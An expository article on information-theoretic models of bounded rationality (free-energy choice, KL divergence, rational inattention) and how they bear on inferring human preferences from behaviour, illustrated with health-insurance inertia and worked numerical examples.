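# Information-theoretic models of bounded rationality and the inference of human preferences

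## Imperfect choices, information measures and the problem of inferring preferences

Information-theoretic models of bounded rationality describe mathematically how an agent (a person, an animal or a machine) chooses when it has too little time, attention, memory or computing power to find the best option every time. They express these limits in units of information and treat a choice as the best available trade-off between utility, a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and an information penalty. The free-energy model penalizes departures from what the agent would have done without deliberating, while the rational inattention model penalizes learning about the world. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists also use such models in reverse, to infer what a person wants from what that person did.

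Inferring preferences from behaviour is hard because different combinations of preferences and limits can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a woman renews her health plan every year, although another plan would give her the same doctors and cover for less money. An observer with only her enrolment records might conclude that she likes her insurer for some reason the records leave out. But she may never have looked at the other plan, or she may have looked once, years ago, and renewed out of habit since.

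Her case is common. Between 2015 and 2018, 82 percent of returning customers of Covered California, the state's marketplace for individual health insurance, chose the plan they had held the year before, according to *Sources of Consumer Inertia in the Individual Health Insurance Market*. Some may have wanted to keep their doctors, and others to avoid the effort of comparing plans and using the website. *Sources of Inertia in Health Plan Choice* (2019) cites earlier findings that consumers are willing to pay hundreds of dollars a month to avoid switching, and aims to estimate three separate causes of that reluctance. "Willing to pay" is an interpretation, since a customer who never saw the cheaper price did not decide to pay anything to avoid switching.

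### Expected utility and revealed preference

The standard theory of choice leaves no room for such doubts. Its object is a prospect, a list of consequences x with their probabilities p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives three conditions on a person's preferences over prospects. The person can rank any two prospects, and the rankings contain no cycles. If P is at least as good as Q and Q at least as good as R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q. And mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a person who meets such conditions ranks prospects by their expected utility:

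V(P) = Σ p(x) u(x)

If utility increases linearly with money, a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 has an expected utility of 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility falls to 0, so a person should prefer the first gamble. The zero point and unit of utility are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) point out in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that expected utility is linear in the probabilities with which an agent takes its actions, so some single action always does at least as well as any mixture, and a perfect maximiser never takes an inferior one. If the woman chooses the old plan in nine years and the new plan in one, with nothing else changed, she can be a perfect maximiser only if she is indifferent between the plans. An observer who assumes she is one has to conclude that she values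 the plans equally, and the nine-to-one split doesn't affect that conclusion.

Economists have long tried to avoid direct claims about what goes on in the chooser's head. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to free the theory of the consumer "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in lecture notes by Isaac, an economist at American University). His approach, revealed preference, infers preferences from purchases. If a shopper buys bundle x when bundle y costs no more, the purchase reveals that x is preferred to y, and strictly preferred if y is cheaper.

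*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the theory that grew out of this idea. Its central condition, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), excludes cycles, so if a chain of purchases reveals x as at least as good as z, no purchase may reveal z as strictly better than x. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, strictly increasing utility function explains all of them. An observer can check this by linear programming and build such a function from the solution. The function is required to be increasing because a constant utility function, that of a consumer who does not care what she gets, fits every data set.

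One bad week can make the method fail. Suppose that in week one apples cost €1 and loaves €2, and a shopper buys 2 apples and 4 loaves for €10. In week two the prices swap, and he buys 4 apples and 2 loaves, again for €10. In each week the other week's basket would have cost €8. Each purchase therefore reveals a strict preference for the basket he bought over the other one, so no increasing utility function fits both.

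Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, objected that tests of this kind are exact, so data can only pass or fail. He used an index proposed by Afriat, which measures how much of the budget an observer must treat as wasted before the contradiction disappears. For the shopper with the apples it is a fifth. Varian then computed such measures for 38 long-term patients at a state hospital, who earned tokens by working and spent them on goods such as cigarettes, candy and clothes while experimenters doubled and halved the prices over seven weeks. Nine of the 38 violated GARP. Most violations were tiny. All but 14 of the weekly purchases were fully efficient, and 12 of those 14 were at least 93 percent efficient. The original experimenters had noted that a one-token error could have explained the violation for at least five subjects. Varian took the result as evidence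 for utility maximisation. It is good evidence that these patients were nearly consistent, but the index measures the size of a departure and not its cause. A lapse of attention, a miscounted token and a change of taste between two weeks can all produce the same efficiency score of 98 percent.

Consistent errors are worse for the method than erratic ones because the test does not detect them. If the woman renews the old plan every year, her choices contain no cycle. A utility function that ranks the old plan first will then fit her records perfectly, even if she has never heard of the new plan.

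### Satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon argued that there was no evidence that people perform the computations of the classical theory in situations of any complexity. He proposed a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity people have, and later named it bounded rationality. His best-known example is satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a preset standard of "good enough", called an aspiration level. For instance, a man selling his house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer above that, though a later buyer might have paid $25,000. Chess players do something similar when they search for a clearly won position instead of valuing every position. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle game allow about 10^24 legal variations, but by searching this way he had to examine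 fewer than 100 lines in each of two test positions.

Simon wanted to describe the procedure by which people decide. Many economists instead kept the assumption that people maximise utility and added the costs of deciding to the problem the agent solves. On that view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, boundedly rational agents are utility maximisers after all, once the constraints are clear. Information-theoretic models mostly take this second approach. They describe people as if they solved a constrained problem, without claiming that anyone consciously solves it.

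### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

A modeller who wants to add limits to the problem needs a way to measure them. The main measures are three quantities from information theory. Each is in nats if computed with natural logarithms and in bits if computed with base-2 logarithms; one nat is about 1.443 bits.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before one sees it:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

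If the woman is equally likely to choose either plan, the entropy of her choice is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which is 1 bit. If she chooses the old plan with probability 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.325 nats (0.469 bits), since an observer can usually guess what she will do. The entropy is zero if she always chooses the same plan.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution p departs from another. In these models the other is usually the default distribution p0, the probabilities with which the agent would choose before deliberating:

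D(p‖p0) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/p0(x)]

If her default is an even split between the old and new plans, and deliberation brings her to choose the new plan with probability 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.368 nats (0.531 bits). If she instead has a habit, a default that puts 0.9 on the old plan, the same behaviour gives a much larger divergence of 1.758 nats (2.536 bits). If she follows the habit, the divergence is zero. The measure is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order of the two distributions matters. Moving from a default of 0.9 and 0.1 to an even split gives 0.511 nats (0.737 bits), not 0.368. If the default gives an option zero probability, any behaviour that includes that option has infinite divergence.

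Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another on average. For a state of the world s and an action a it is

I(S;A) = Σ p(s) Σ p(a|s) ln [p(a|s)/p(a)]

where the first sum runs over states and the second over actions. The term p(a|s) is the probability of the action in that state, and p(a) is its overall probability. Suppose that each year either plan is equally likely to be the cheaper one. A customer who picks the cheaper plan nine times out of ten, whichever it is, has a mutual information of 0.368 nats (0.531 bits) between price and choice. The number is the same as the first KL divergence above, and for a reason: mutual information is the average KL divergence between what the agent does in each state and what it does overall. A customer who always finds the cheaper plan reaches the maximum of 0.693 nats, or 1 bit.

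The woman who takes the old plan with probability 0.9 whatever the prices is fairly predictable, but the mutual information between her choices and the prices is zero. It would also be zero for a customer who had studied the price list carefully but liked her insurer too much for prices to affect her choice.

### The forward and inverse problems

Going from an agent's utility and limits to its behaviour is the forward problem. Going from behaviour to utility is the inverse problem, and one can write it as an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Let U stand for the person's utility function, θ for the person's limits and habits, and D for the recorded choices. Then

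P(U, θ | D) = P(D | U, θ) P(U, θ) / P(D)

The left side is the probability of each combination of wants and limits given the data, which the observer is trying to find. The prior, P(U, θ), is the observer's opinion before seeing any choices, and P(D) makes the probabilities add up to one. The likelihood, P(D | U, θ), is the probability that a person with this utility and these limits would have made these choices. Solving the forward problem gives this likelihood, so the observer needs a model of how the person chooses before starting on the inverse problem. Perfect maximisation is one such model, and it assigns zero likelihood to any choice short of the best. The logit likelihood, a common replacement, makes better options more probable without excluding the worse ones.

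Some invented numbers for the health plan show how much depends on this term. The observer starts with three explanations and gives each a probability of one third. All three predict renewal in an ordinary year with probability 0.9. After four renewals each has the same likelihood, 0.9 to the fourth power or 0.656, so the probabilities are still one third, as they would be after forty renewals. In the fifth year the marketplace ends automatic renewal and makes every customer choose a plan with both prices on the screen. The woman picks the old plan again.

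| Explanation | Probability of renewing in an ordinary year | Probability of picking the old plan in the fresh choice | Observer's final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers the old plan | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| She prefers the new plan but had never looked | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| She prefers the new plan but acts from habit | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The fresh choice nearly rules out the second explanation but leaves the third with much of its probability. This result depends on the 0.5 in the last row, which came from the observer's model of habit, not from the woman's records. If habits are stronger and the true figure is 0.9, the probability that she prefers the old plan is only 0.47. An observer who assumed she was a perfect maximiser would have been certain of that preference after the first renewal. The observer also cannot test whether she maximises anything at all by looking for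 a goal that fits her choices, because, as Ortega and colleagues remark, for any pattern of behaviour one can construct an objective that the behaviour optimises.

To judge policies, economists need to know why customers stay with a plan. A simpler website helps customers who stay because comparing plans is a nuisance, but pushing people towards a cheaper plan takes away something they want if they stay for continuity of care. Such policies can also affect the whole market. In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, Handel (2013) used a change in a large firm's employee insurance to estimate inertia alongside attitudes to risk and expected health costs. He found that nudging people towards better individual choices would make adverse selection, the sorting of costlier patients into particular plans, substantially worse. To calculate this, he first had to separate what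 employees wanted from what they did by inertia.

Cognitive scientists face the problem of inferring preferences in laboratory experiments. A participant who picks the worse of two options in a fifth of the trials may value them almost equally, or may value them very differently but pay little attention. Cognitive scientists also study how people solve this inverse problem every day, when they watch someone act and guess what that person wants.

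Users can rarely write down everything they want from an AI assistant, so the assistant has to learn part of it from what they do. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning when the aim is to recover a reward function, a utility that accrues step by step. An assistant that took the woman's renewals for a preference would go on renewing the plan for her. According to a research abstract published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, making a machine better at decisions may make the outcome worse if the machine has the wrong objective. The project it describes would extend inverse reinforcement learning into a cooperative game between human and machine, and study how the computational limits of both affect the machine's chances of acquiring the right values.

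## Choice as a trade-off between utility and departure from a default

The free-energy model provides one likelihood for the inverse problem. In this model an agent starts with default probabilities p0 over a set of options, deliberates, and ends with the probabilities p that maximise

F[p] = Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/p0(x)]

The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the KL divergence from the default, and 1/β is the utility subtracted for each nat of divergence. A modeller could penalise departures from a default in many other ways, for instance by their squares. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, set out to derive the KL penalty from a few assumptions about the resources deliberation uses.

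### Three axioms and a logarithm

Ortega and Braun describe deliberation as a series of steps that rule possibilities out. Before a step the agent knows that B holds, and after it the agent knows that A holds as well. The step costs ρ(A|B), in dollars, time or any other measure of effort. They assume three things about this cost:

1. It depends only on probability, so ρ(A|B) = f(p(A|B)) for some real-valued function f.
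2. It is additive, so ρ(A∩B|C) = ρ(A|C) + ρ(B|A∩C). Narrowing things down in two steps costs as much as doing it in one.
3. It is monotonic. A less probable result always costs more than a more probable one.

The logarithm appears because probabilities multiply where costs add. If the first step has probability p and the second has probability q, the two together have probability pq, so f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). Setting p and q to 1 gives f(1) = 0, which means that learning something already certain is free. Repeating a step n times gives f(pⁿ) = n f(p), and the same reasoning with roots extends the rule to all fractional powers. Axiom 3 excludes jumps in between, so the rule holds for every power. Since any probability p is 1/e raised to the power −ln p, it follows that f(p) = −ln p × f(1/e). With the positive constant f(1/e) written as 1/β, this is

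f(p) = −(1/β) ln p

If ruling out half of the possibilities takes one unit of effort, ruling out three quarters takes two and ruling out seven eighths takes three.

These axioms set a price on narrowing down an event, while the model needs a price for changing a whole distribution. Ortega and colleagues close the gap with a picture of nested regions. Before deliberation the agent may land anywhere in a region Q, and option x takes up a share p0(x) of it. Deliberation shrinks Q to a smaller region P, in which x takes up a share p(x). Let a(x) be the fraction of x's part of Q that survives. The surviving part of x then makes up p0(x)a(x) of Q, and it also makes up p(x) times the probability of P. Hence, for every option,

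Pr(P|Q) = a(x) p0(x)/p(x)

Taking −(1/β) ln of both sides and averaging over p gives the total cost of deliberation:

C(P|Q) = Σ p(x) c(x) + (1/β) Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/p0(x)], where c(x) = −(1/β) ln a(x)

Ortega and colleagues define the utility of x as a constant minus c(x), so minimising the total cost is the same as maximising the free energy.

The definition makes utility another name for how easily an option survives deliberation, whereas most people would say that an option survives because the agent values it. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) avoids this by treating utility and probability as separate from the start and connecting them only through the agent's optimisation. A reader who dislikes the definition can do the same and take the free energy as the objective directly.

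### The solution and a worked example

To solve the problem, let Z = Σ p0(x) exp(βU(x)) and consider the distribution

p*(x) = p0(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z

Rearranged, this says that U(x) = (1/β) ln [Z p*(x)/p0(x)]. Substituting that into the objective turns it into

F[p] = (1/β) ln Z − (1/β) D(p‖p*)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So for positive β, p* maximizes the free energy, and the maximum is (1/β) ln Z. Ortega and Braun call this value the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed utility that the agent would accept in place of the choice after accounting for the effort of deliberating.

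In the solution, the odds of choosing option a over option b are their default odds multiplied by exp(β[U(a) − U(b)]). Suppose that, out of habit, the woman with the health plan has a default probability of 0.9 for the old plan and 0.1 for the new one. She is equally likely to choose either plan if she values the new one more by ln 9/β, or about 2.2/β. If she has never heard of the new plan and her default gives it zero probability, she will not choose it at any value of β.

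With a uniform default, the solution reduces to the logit rule. Choices that follow this rule do not by themselves show that people are trading utility against departure from the default. As Ortega and Braun note, the economist Daniel McFadden also derived the rule by assuming that people always choose the option with the highest utility, but that the utilities are subject to random noise with a particular distribution.

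For example, an agent might choose between options A, B and C, which have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 and default probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. At β = 1, the three terms of Z are 0.1 × e = 0.272, 0.2 × e^0.5 = 0.330 and 0.7, so Z is 1.302. Dividing each term by Z gives the choice probabilities.

| β | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected utility | KL divergence (nats) | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
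| −∞ | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.357 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.043, 0.141, 0.816 | 0.114 | 0.039 | 0.153 |
| 0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.209, 0.253, 0.538 | 0.336 | 0.072 | 0.264 |
| 5 | 0.826, 0.136, 0.039 | 0.893 | 1.577 | 0.578 |
| +∞ | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2.303 | 1 |

At β = 1, deliberation raises the expected utility from 0.2 to 0.336, and subtracting the penalty of 0.072 for departing from the default leaves 0.264. The agent still chooses C, the worst option, most often, so an observer who ignored the default would infer the reverse of its true ranking. At β = 5, the penalty is only 0.2 per nat, and the agent departs much further from the default. The departure is 1.577 nats, for a total penalty of 0.315, and the agent chooses A more than four times out of five.

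As β approaches zero, the penalty per nat of divergence grows without bound, so the agent stays at its default and the choice is worth only the default's expected utility. As β goes to infinity, the penalty per nat falls to zero. The agent then takes A every time and keeps the full utility of 1, even though its divergence from the default, ln 10, is larger than at any finite positive β.

A perfect maximiser never needs to randomise its choices, but this agent does. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, gave one explanation. They proved that maximising free energy is mathematically equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary. After the agent fixes its probabilities, the adversary subtracts an amount from each option's utility and incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with those amounts. Its best strategy is to subtract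 most from the options whose probabilities the agent has raised most relative to its default. At β = 1 in the example, it subtracts 0.736 from A and 0.236 from B, and adds 0.264 to C. All three options are then worth 0.264, the certainty equivalent. If the agent put all its probability on A, the adversary would subtract more from A and leave the agent worse off.

### Negative β

For negative β, the term −(1/β) D(p‖p*) is positive for every p other than p*, so p* minimises the objective. The agent leans towards options with low utility, and as β → −∞ it always takes the worst one. Ortega and Braun call such an agent anti-rational. A negative β is rarely a useful description of a person's own choices.

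Negative values of β are more useful for events that the agent doesn't control. In that case p0 is the agent's belief about what will happen, and β determines how far the agent shifts that belief towards good or bad outcomes. At β = 0 the agent uses p0 unchanged. It is optimistic when β is positive, expecting only the best outcome as β goes to infinity, and pessimistic when β is negative. In the table, a lottery with the default probabilities is worth 0.2 to an agent with β = 0 but 0.153 to one with β = −1.

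Ortega and colleagues apply this to an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. A person bets on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two boxes, each with 100 black and white balls, but sees the contents of only one. Most people bet on the box they can see. When the experimenter then changes the winning colour from black to white, most still bet on the visible box, and no single belief about the hidden box can justify both bets. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of expected utility theory, made the same choices. If the visible box is half black, the person considers every mixture in the hidden box equally likely, and winning is worth 1, then at β = −1 the hidden box is worth about 0.46 whichever colour wins, and the visible one is worth 0.5. The model therefore reproduces the pattern by representing distrust of the belief separately from the belief itself. Ortega and Braun concede that the Allais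 paradox, another anomaly, is harder to explain and may require β to change with the context.

### Deliberation as random search

An agent that searches by drawing possibilities at random until one lands in a target of probability p needs 1/p draws on average. The logarithmic cost −(1/β) ln p is therefore 1/β times the logarithm of the expected number of draws.

Ortega and colleagues turn this into a procedure known as rejection sampling:

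1. Draw an option x from the default p0.
2. Accept it with probability exp(β[U(x) − U*]), where U* is a target at least as high as the best available utility.
3. If it is rejected, draw again.

The probability of drawing and accepting x is proportional to p0(x) exp(βU(x)), so the accepted option follows the free-energy solution exactly. The agent never has to compute Z or compare all the options. The procedure resembles Simon's satisficing, except that the test of what is good enough is partly random. It can also run in parallel, because the agent can test each option without looking at the others.

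In the three-option example, with U* = 1, the agent always accepts A. At β = 1 it accepts B with probability 0.61 and C with probability 0.37, and it needs 2.09 draws on average. At β = 5 those probabilities fall to 0.08 and 0.007, and the average rises to 8.26 draws. A perfectly rational agent would wait for A, which takes ten draws on average. But the agent has to know a suitable target U*. If it sets U* below the best utility, it chooses with the wrong probabilities, and if it sets U* at 1.2, it needs about 22 draws at β = 5 instead of 8.

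The logarithm of the expected number of draws is not the KL divergence alone. It splits into two parts:

ln E[N] = D(p‖p0) + β(U* − E[U])

where E[N] is the expected number of draws and E[U] is the expected utility. At β = 1 the left side is 0.736, of which the KL divergence contributes 0.072, about a tenth. At β = 5 it contributes 1.577 out of 2.111. The remainder reflects how far the agent falls short of its target on average. Only in the limit of perfect rationality does the KL divergence account for the whole search. Descriptions of KL divergence as "the cost of searching" are therefore loose for an agent with a low β.

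To show how the procedure scales, Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent choosing among one million policies, or plans of action. They squared a million evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, assigned the results to the policies at random as utilities, and gave the agent a uniform default. They recorded 300 choices for each value of β. Utility rose with search effort but at a diminishing rate, and the number of policies inspected grew roughly in proportion to β. According to the acceptance formula, at β = 100 the agent inspects about 200 policies on average and obtains a utility of about 0.99, whereas finding the best policy for certain would take a million inspections.

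The agent would do equally well with a billion policies if the utilities had the same spread, since the effort depends on how common good options are and not on how many options there are. For the same reason, dividing an option into variants that share its default probability leaves everything unchanged. The logit rule with a uniform default lacks this property. If C comes in two versions and each of the four options gets equal weight, the chance of choosing A at β = 1 drops from 0.51 to 0.43, though nothing of value has changed. The free-energy model escapes the problem only if the modeller knows how the default divides among the options, which is often the hardest thing to find out. (The default can also come from an optimisation of its own, as in rational inattention.)

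Ortega and Braun also link β to a simpler search, in which an agent makes a fixed number of draws and keeps the best. They prove that the distribution of choices from this search comes exponentially close to the one given by β as β and the number of draws grow together. The result is weaker than it sounds, because both distributions concentrate on the best option anyway. They can differ when β and the number of draws are small. In the example, keeping the better of two draws from the default gives probabilities of 0.19, 0.32 and 0.49, which no value of β reproduces. The expected utility is 0.35, compared with 0.336 for rejection sampling at β = 1, which takes slightly more than two draws on average. With eight draws, keeping the best yields 0.756, which is less than the 0.893 from rejection sampling at β = 5 with about the same number of draws.

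### The regress argument

Ortega and colleagues reject meta-reasoning, in which an agent weighs the benefits of thinking against the effort it takes, as a definition of bounded rationality. An agent that finds it too hard to maximise U might maximise U − C instead, where C measures the effort of working out each policy. But U − C is another utility function, and maximising it perfectly also takes effort. Accounting for that effort creates a third problem, and so on without end, with each problem typically harder than the one before. They conclude that no agent can take full account of its own resources for deliberation, though it may still reason about some of them.

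Their own solution is interrupted deliberation. In Ortega and Braun's example, an antelope that sees a predator has no time to compare every escape route, let alone to calculate how long to spend comparing them. It tries to find the best route until it has to run. Formally, the agent works through a sequence of provisional answers, each of which is optimal for U minus some penalty. It doesn't know which penalty will apply, because the interruption determines that. When interrupted, it acts on the answer it has reached. Ortega and Lee explain that the agent only ever tries to maximise the original utility and runs out of resources, but to an outside observer it appears to be deliberately optimising the free energy.

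This removes the regress, but it doesn't explain why the penalty is a KL divergence, because every choice fits some penalty C, just as every behaviour fits some objective. The form of the penalty has to come from either the axioms or a specific procedure such as rejection sampling.

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths hold a resource-rational view, in which people use the mental strategies that best balance the quality of decisions against the computation they require, and the theorist works out which strategies those are. The regress argument seems to rule out this approach. Ortega and colleagues mention this research only briefly, and observe that practical versions often rely on meta-reasoning.

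The regress argument doesn't refute the resource-rational view, because people don't have to solve the whole optimisation afresh for each decision. A good strategy can come from evolution or years of practice, and a person can then use it without calculating the resources it uses. Someone may also choose between two strategies by a quick rule that is not itself optimal, which stops the regress. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, defend the free-energy model in much the same way. They write that every model in which agents reason about their own resources faces the regress, and that a way out is to treat the trade-off as an "as if" description of behaviour.

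The information-theoretic models also optimise over costs. Ortega and Braun illustrate bounded search with an agent that draws numbered balls from an urn and keeps the highest number so far. The numbers run from 1 to 10, with the high ones rare, and each draw costs 0.02. They calculate that the agent should stop after about 35 draws, when another draw would gain less than it costs. Gottwald and Braun (2019) likewise point out that an agent choosing between decision problems should compare their free energies, which include the cost of solving them. Resource-rational and information-theoretic models differ more in what they count as a cost. A resource-rational model attaches costs to a particular algorithm, so it can also predict which strategy a person will use and how long it will take, whereas the free-energy model by itself predicts only the final probabilities.

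### Other prices for deliberation

The most serious objection to the model is that KL divergence need not match the amount of computation a choice requires. Finding one name in an unordered list of 1,024 can take up to 1,023 checks. If the list is alphabetical, it takes ten, because each comparison with the middle entry lets the person discard half of the remaining names. Both searches narrow 1,024 equally likely entries to one, so the KL divergence is 10 bits in each case. The problem comes from the first axiom, which assumes that the computation required depends only on probabilities and not on the method used.

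Gottwald and Braun accept much of this in their 2020 paper. The cost depends only on where deliberation starts and ends. When only one resource varies, such as time, the cost can stand in for that resource, but it can't show how an agent should trade time against memory or energy. Ortega and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how information costs relate to computer scientists' measures of time and memory.

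The 2019 paper by Gottwald and Braun offers a more general foundation. It starts from the smallest step that reduces uncertainty, moving a little probability from a less likely option to a more likely one. Economists call the reverse step a Pigou-Dalton transfer, in which income moves from a richer person to a poorer one. The paper defines a cost function as any measure that rises with every uncertainty-reducing step.

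If the default isn't uniform, the options are divided into equally likely cells. In the three-option example, A gets one cell, B two and C seven, each with a default probability of 0.1. At β = 1, the probability of each cell is 0.209 for A, 0.127 for B and 0.077 for C. Deliberation has moved probability from C's cells to the others, so its cost is positive under every admissible cost function.

These functions can order two distributions differently by cost. With a uniform default, some assign a higher cost to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) than to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and others do the reverse. The first distribution has the larger top probability, but the second has the larger combined probability for its top two options, so no series of the permitted small steps can turn either one into the other.

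KL divergence is one member of this large family, and another is a squared cost, the sum of p(x)²/p0(x) minus 1. Under this second measure, choosing one of 1,024 equally likely entries in a single step comes to 1,023, while ten successive halvings come to 1 each, just like the two ways of searching the list. Gottwald and Braun prove that for a broad class of cost functions, splitting a decision into stages never raises the total and may lower it. KL divergence, up to a constant factor, is the only cost function for which splitting makes no difference. They suggest that it may therefore represent the minimum cost of any method, though they acknowledge that they have not proved this in general.

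The choice of cost function affects behaviour, though sometimes only slightly. Suppose an agent has the squared cost, with β set so that its expected utility is 0.336, the same as the free-energy agent's at β = 1. It chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 0.199, 0.274 and 0.528, compared with 0.209, 0.253 and 0.538 for the free-energy agent. It would take thousands of choices to tell the two apart. The difference grows as deliberation gets easier (higher β). At β = 10, the agent with the squared cost never chooses C, while the free-energy agent gives some probability to every option in its default at any finite β.

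Gottwald and Braun show that as β rises, the probabilities of a free-energy agent become less uncertain relative to the default by every admissible measure, not only by KL divergence. A modeller can therefore still read a higher β as more deliberation, even if the model is wrong about exactly how much effort thinking takes. But the exponential form of the choice rule depends on additivity, the second of Ortega and Braun's axioms, and anyone who thinks people save effort by breaking decisions into parts has good reason to doubt that axiom.

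### What comes from physics

Ortega and Braun present the model as a form of thermodynamics. They imagine a single molecule in a box at constant temperature T. Pushing a piston up from below ensures that the molecule is in the upper part of the box, which is a fraction p of the volume. For an ideal gas, this takes work of −kT ln p, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The formula matches the one in the axioms, with kT in place of 1/β. They connect it with Landauer's principle, which relates units of information to units of energy.

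The comparison with thermodynamics supports the claim that no physical agent can process information without using resources. It also provides existing mathematics, including the solution for p* and the role of Z, and helps interpret the certainty equivalent. In thermodynamics, free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. If all the molecules in a box move to the left, they can drive a turbine, but if the same energy is spread over random motion, some of it cannot do work. Similarly, an agent that cannot fully control what it chooses gets less value from its options than the best one offers.

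The rest of the comparison with physics is an analogy, since utility isn't energy and β isn't the temperature of anybody's brain. Ortega and Braun say that setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions would follow the same formula with different conversion factors, so the physics gives the form of the cost but not its size for a human being. Gottwald and Braun write in their 2020 paper that such models were only vaguely inspired by physical free energy and share its name mainly because the formulas look alike. They also distinguish this trade-off from variational free energy, which measures how far a distribution departs from a reference function and is used in Karl Friston's theory of the brain.

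At room temperature, the minimum energy physically required for the 1.577 nats the example agent uses at β = 5 would be about 6.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This is far too little to explain why a person would ever choose the worst of three options.

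## Paying to learn about the world: rational inattention

The free-energy model takes the agent's default as given and assumes that the agent only needs to deliberate to find the best option. In rational inattention, the agent doesn't initially know what its options are worth. Finding out takes attention, so the agent has to decide how much to learn and about what.

Christopher Sims introduced rational inattention in papers published in 1998 and 2003. He measured what a person learns by mutual information, which economists also call the Shannon cost. Most early applications concerned saving and price setting, where a person can choose any amount. Such problems usually have to be solved numerically. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, solved the model for a choice among a finite number of options.

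### From signals to a weighted logit rule

The agent begins with a prior p(s) over states of the world, and the state fixes the utility U(a,s) of every action a. It then chooses a signal, which can be any random message whose probabilities depend on the state. The signal could be a precise answer to a narrow question, a vague impression of everything, or something in between. Each nat of mutual information between signal and state lowers the agent's utility by λ. After seeing the signal, the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Matějka and McKay justify this information penalty by imagining an agent that asks yes-or-no questions, each of which lowers its utility by the same fixed amount. The expected number of questions is roughly proportional to the information gained.

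Sims's 2003 version gave the agent a fixed capacity for information instead of subtracting λ per nat from its payoff. Within a single problem the two versions lead to the same formulas, with λ as the marginal value of capacity, but they differ when the stakes change. Doubling every payoff has the same effect on behaviour as halving λ, so an agent with a fixed λ learns more when more is at stake, while an agent with a fixed capacity cannot.

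Signals drop out of the problem at this point. If two different signals lead to the same action, the agent has paid to tell them apart and gained nothing, so an optimal agent needs only one signal per action. Its whole strategy is then the set of probabilities p(a|s) of taking each action in each state, and it chooses them to maximise

Σ p(s) Σ p(a|s) U(a,s) − λ I(S;A)

Theorem 1 of Matějka and McKay gives the form of the solution for any positive λ:

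p(a|s) = p(a) exp(U(a,s)/λ) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ p(b) exp(U(b,s)/λ)

Here p(a) is the probability of action a averaged over the states, and the sum in Z(s) runs over all actions b. This is the free-energy solution with β = 1/λ and with p(a) in place of the default.

To see why, suppose that the agent had some fixed default q and paid λ times its KL divergence from q in each state. Its average divergence would be

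Σ p(s) D(p(·|s)‖q) = I(S;A) + D(p‖q)

where p in the last term stands for the overall action probabilities. That term is zero only if the default equals the agent's own average behaviour. Mutual information is therefore the smallest average KL divergence that any default allows, and a rationally inattentive agent acts like a free-energy agent that also picks its best default. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025), in *Modeling information acquisition*, build a much larger family of costs on the same principle. They measure how far the signal's distribution in each state lies from a common reference distribution, and choose the reference that makes the total smallest.

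It remains to find the weights p(a). Substituting the solution back into the objective turns it into λ Σ p(s) ln Z(s), the average over states of the certainty equivalents from the free-energy model, and the best weights maximise this. For every action that the agent ever takes, they satisfy

Σ p(s) exp(U(a,s)/λ) / Z(s) = 1

Matějka and McKay call this the normalisation condition. Multiplying both sides by p(a) shows that the action's probabilities in the separate states must average to p(a). The weights depend on the prior and on λ, but not on which state occurs.

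### A two-state example

Suppose there are two states and two actions, and the agent earns 1 if its action matches the state and 0 otherwise. Let λ be 1 and the prior on state 1 be 0.7. Subtracting the normalisation condition for action 2 from the one for action 1 gives 0.7/Z(1) = 0.3/Z(2), where Z(1) = 1 + (e − 1)p(1) and Z(2) = e − (e − 1)p(1). Solving for p(1) gives 0.933, and the theorem then gives the probability of each action in each state.

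| Prior on state 1 | Action 1 overall | Action 1 in state 1 | Action 2 in state 2 | Information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.111 |
| 0.6 | 0.716 | 0.873 | 0.518 | 0.091 |
| 0.7 | 0.933 | 0.974 | 0.164 | 0.029 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

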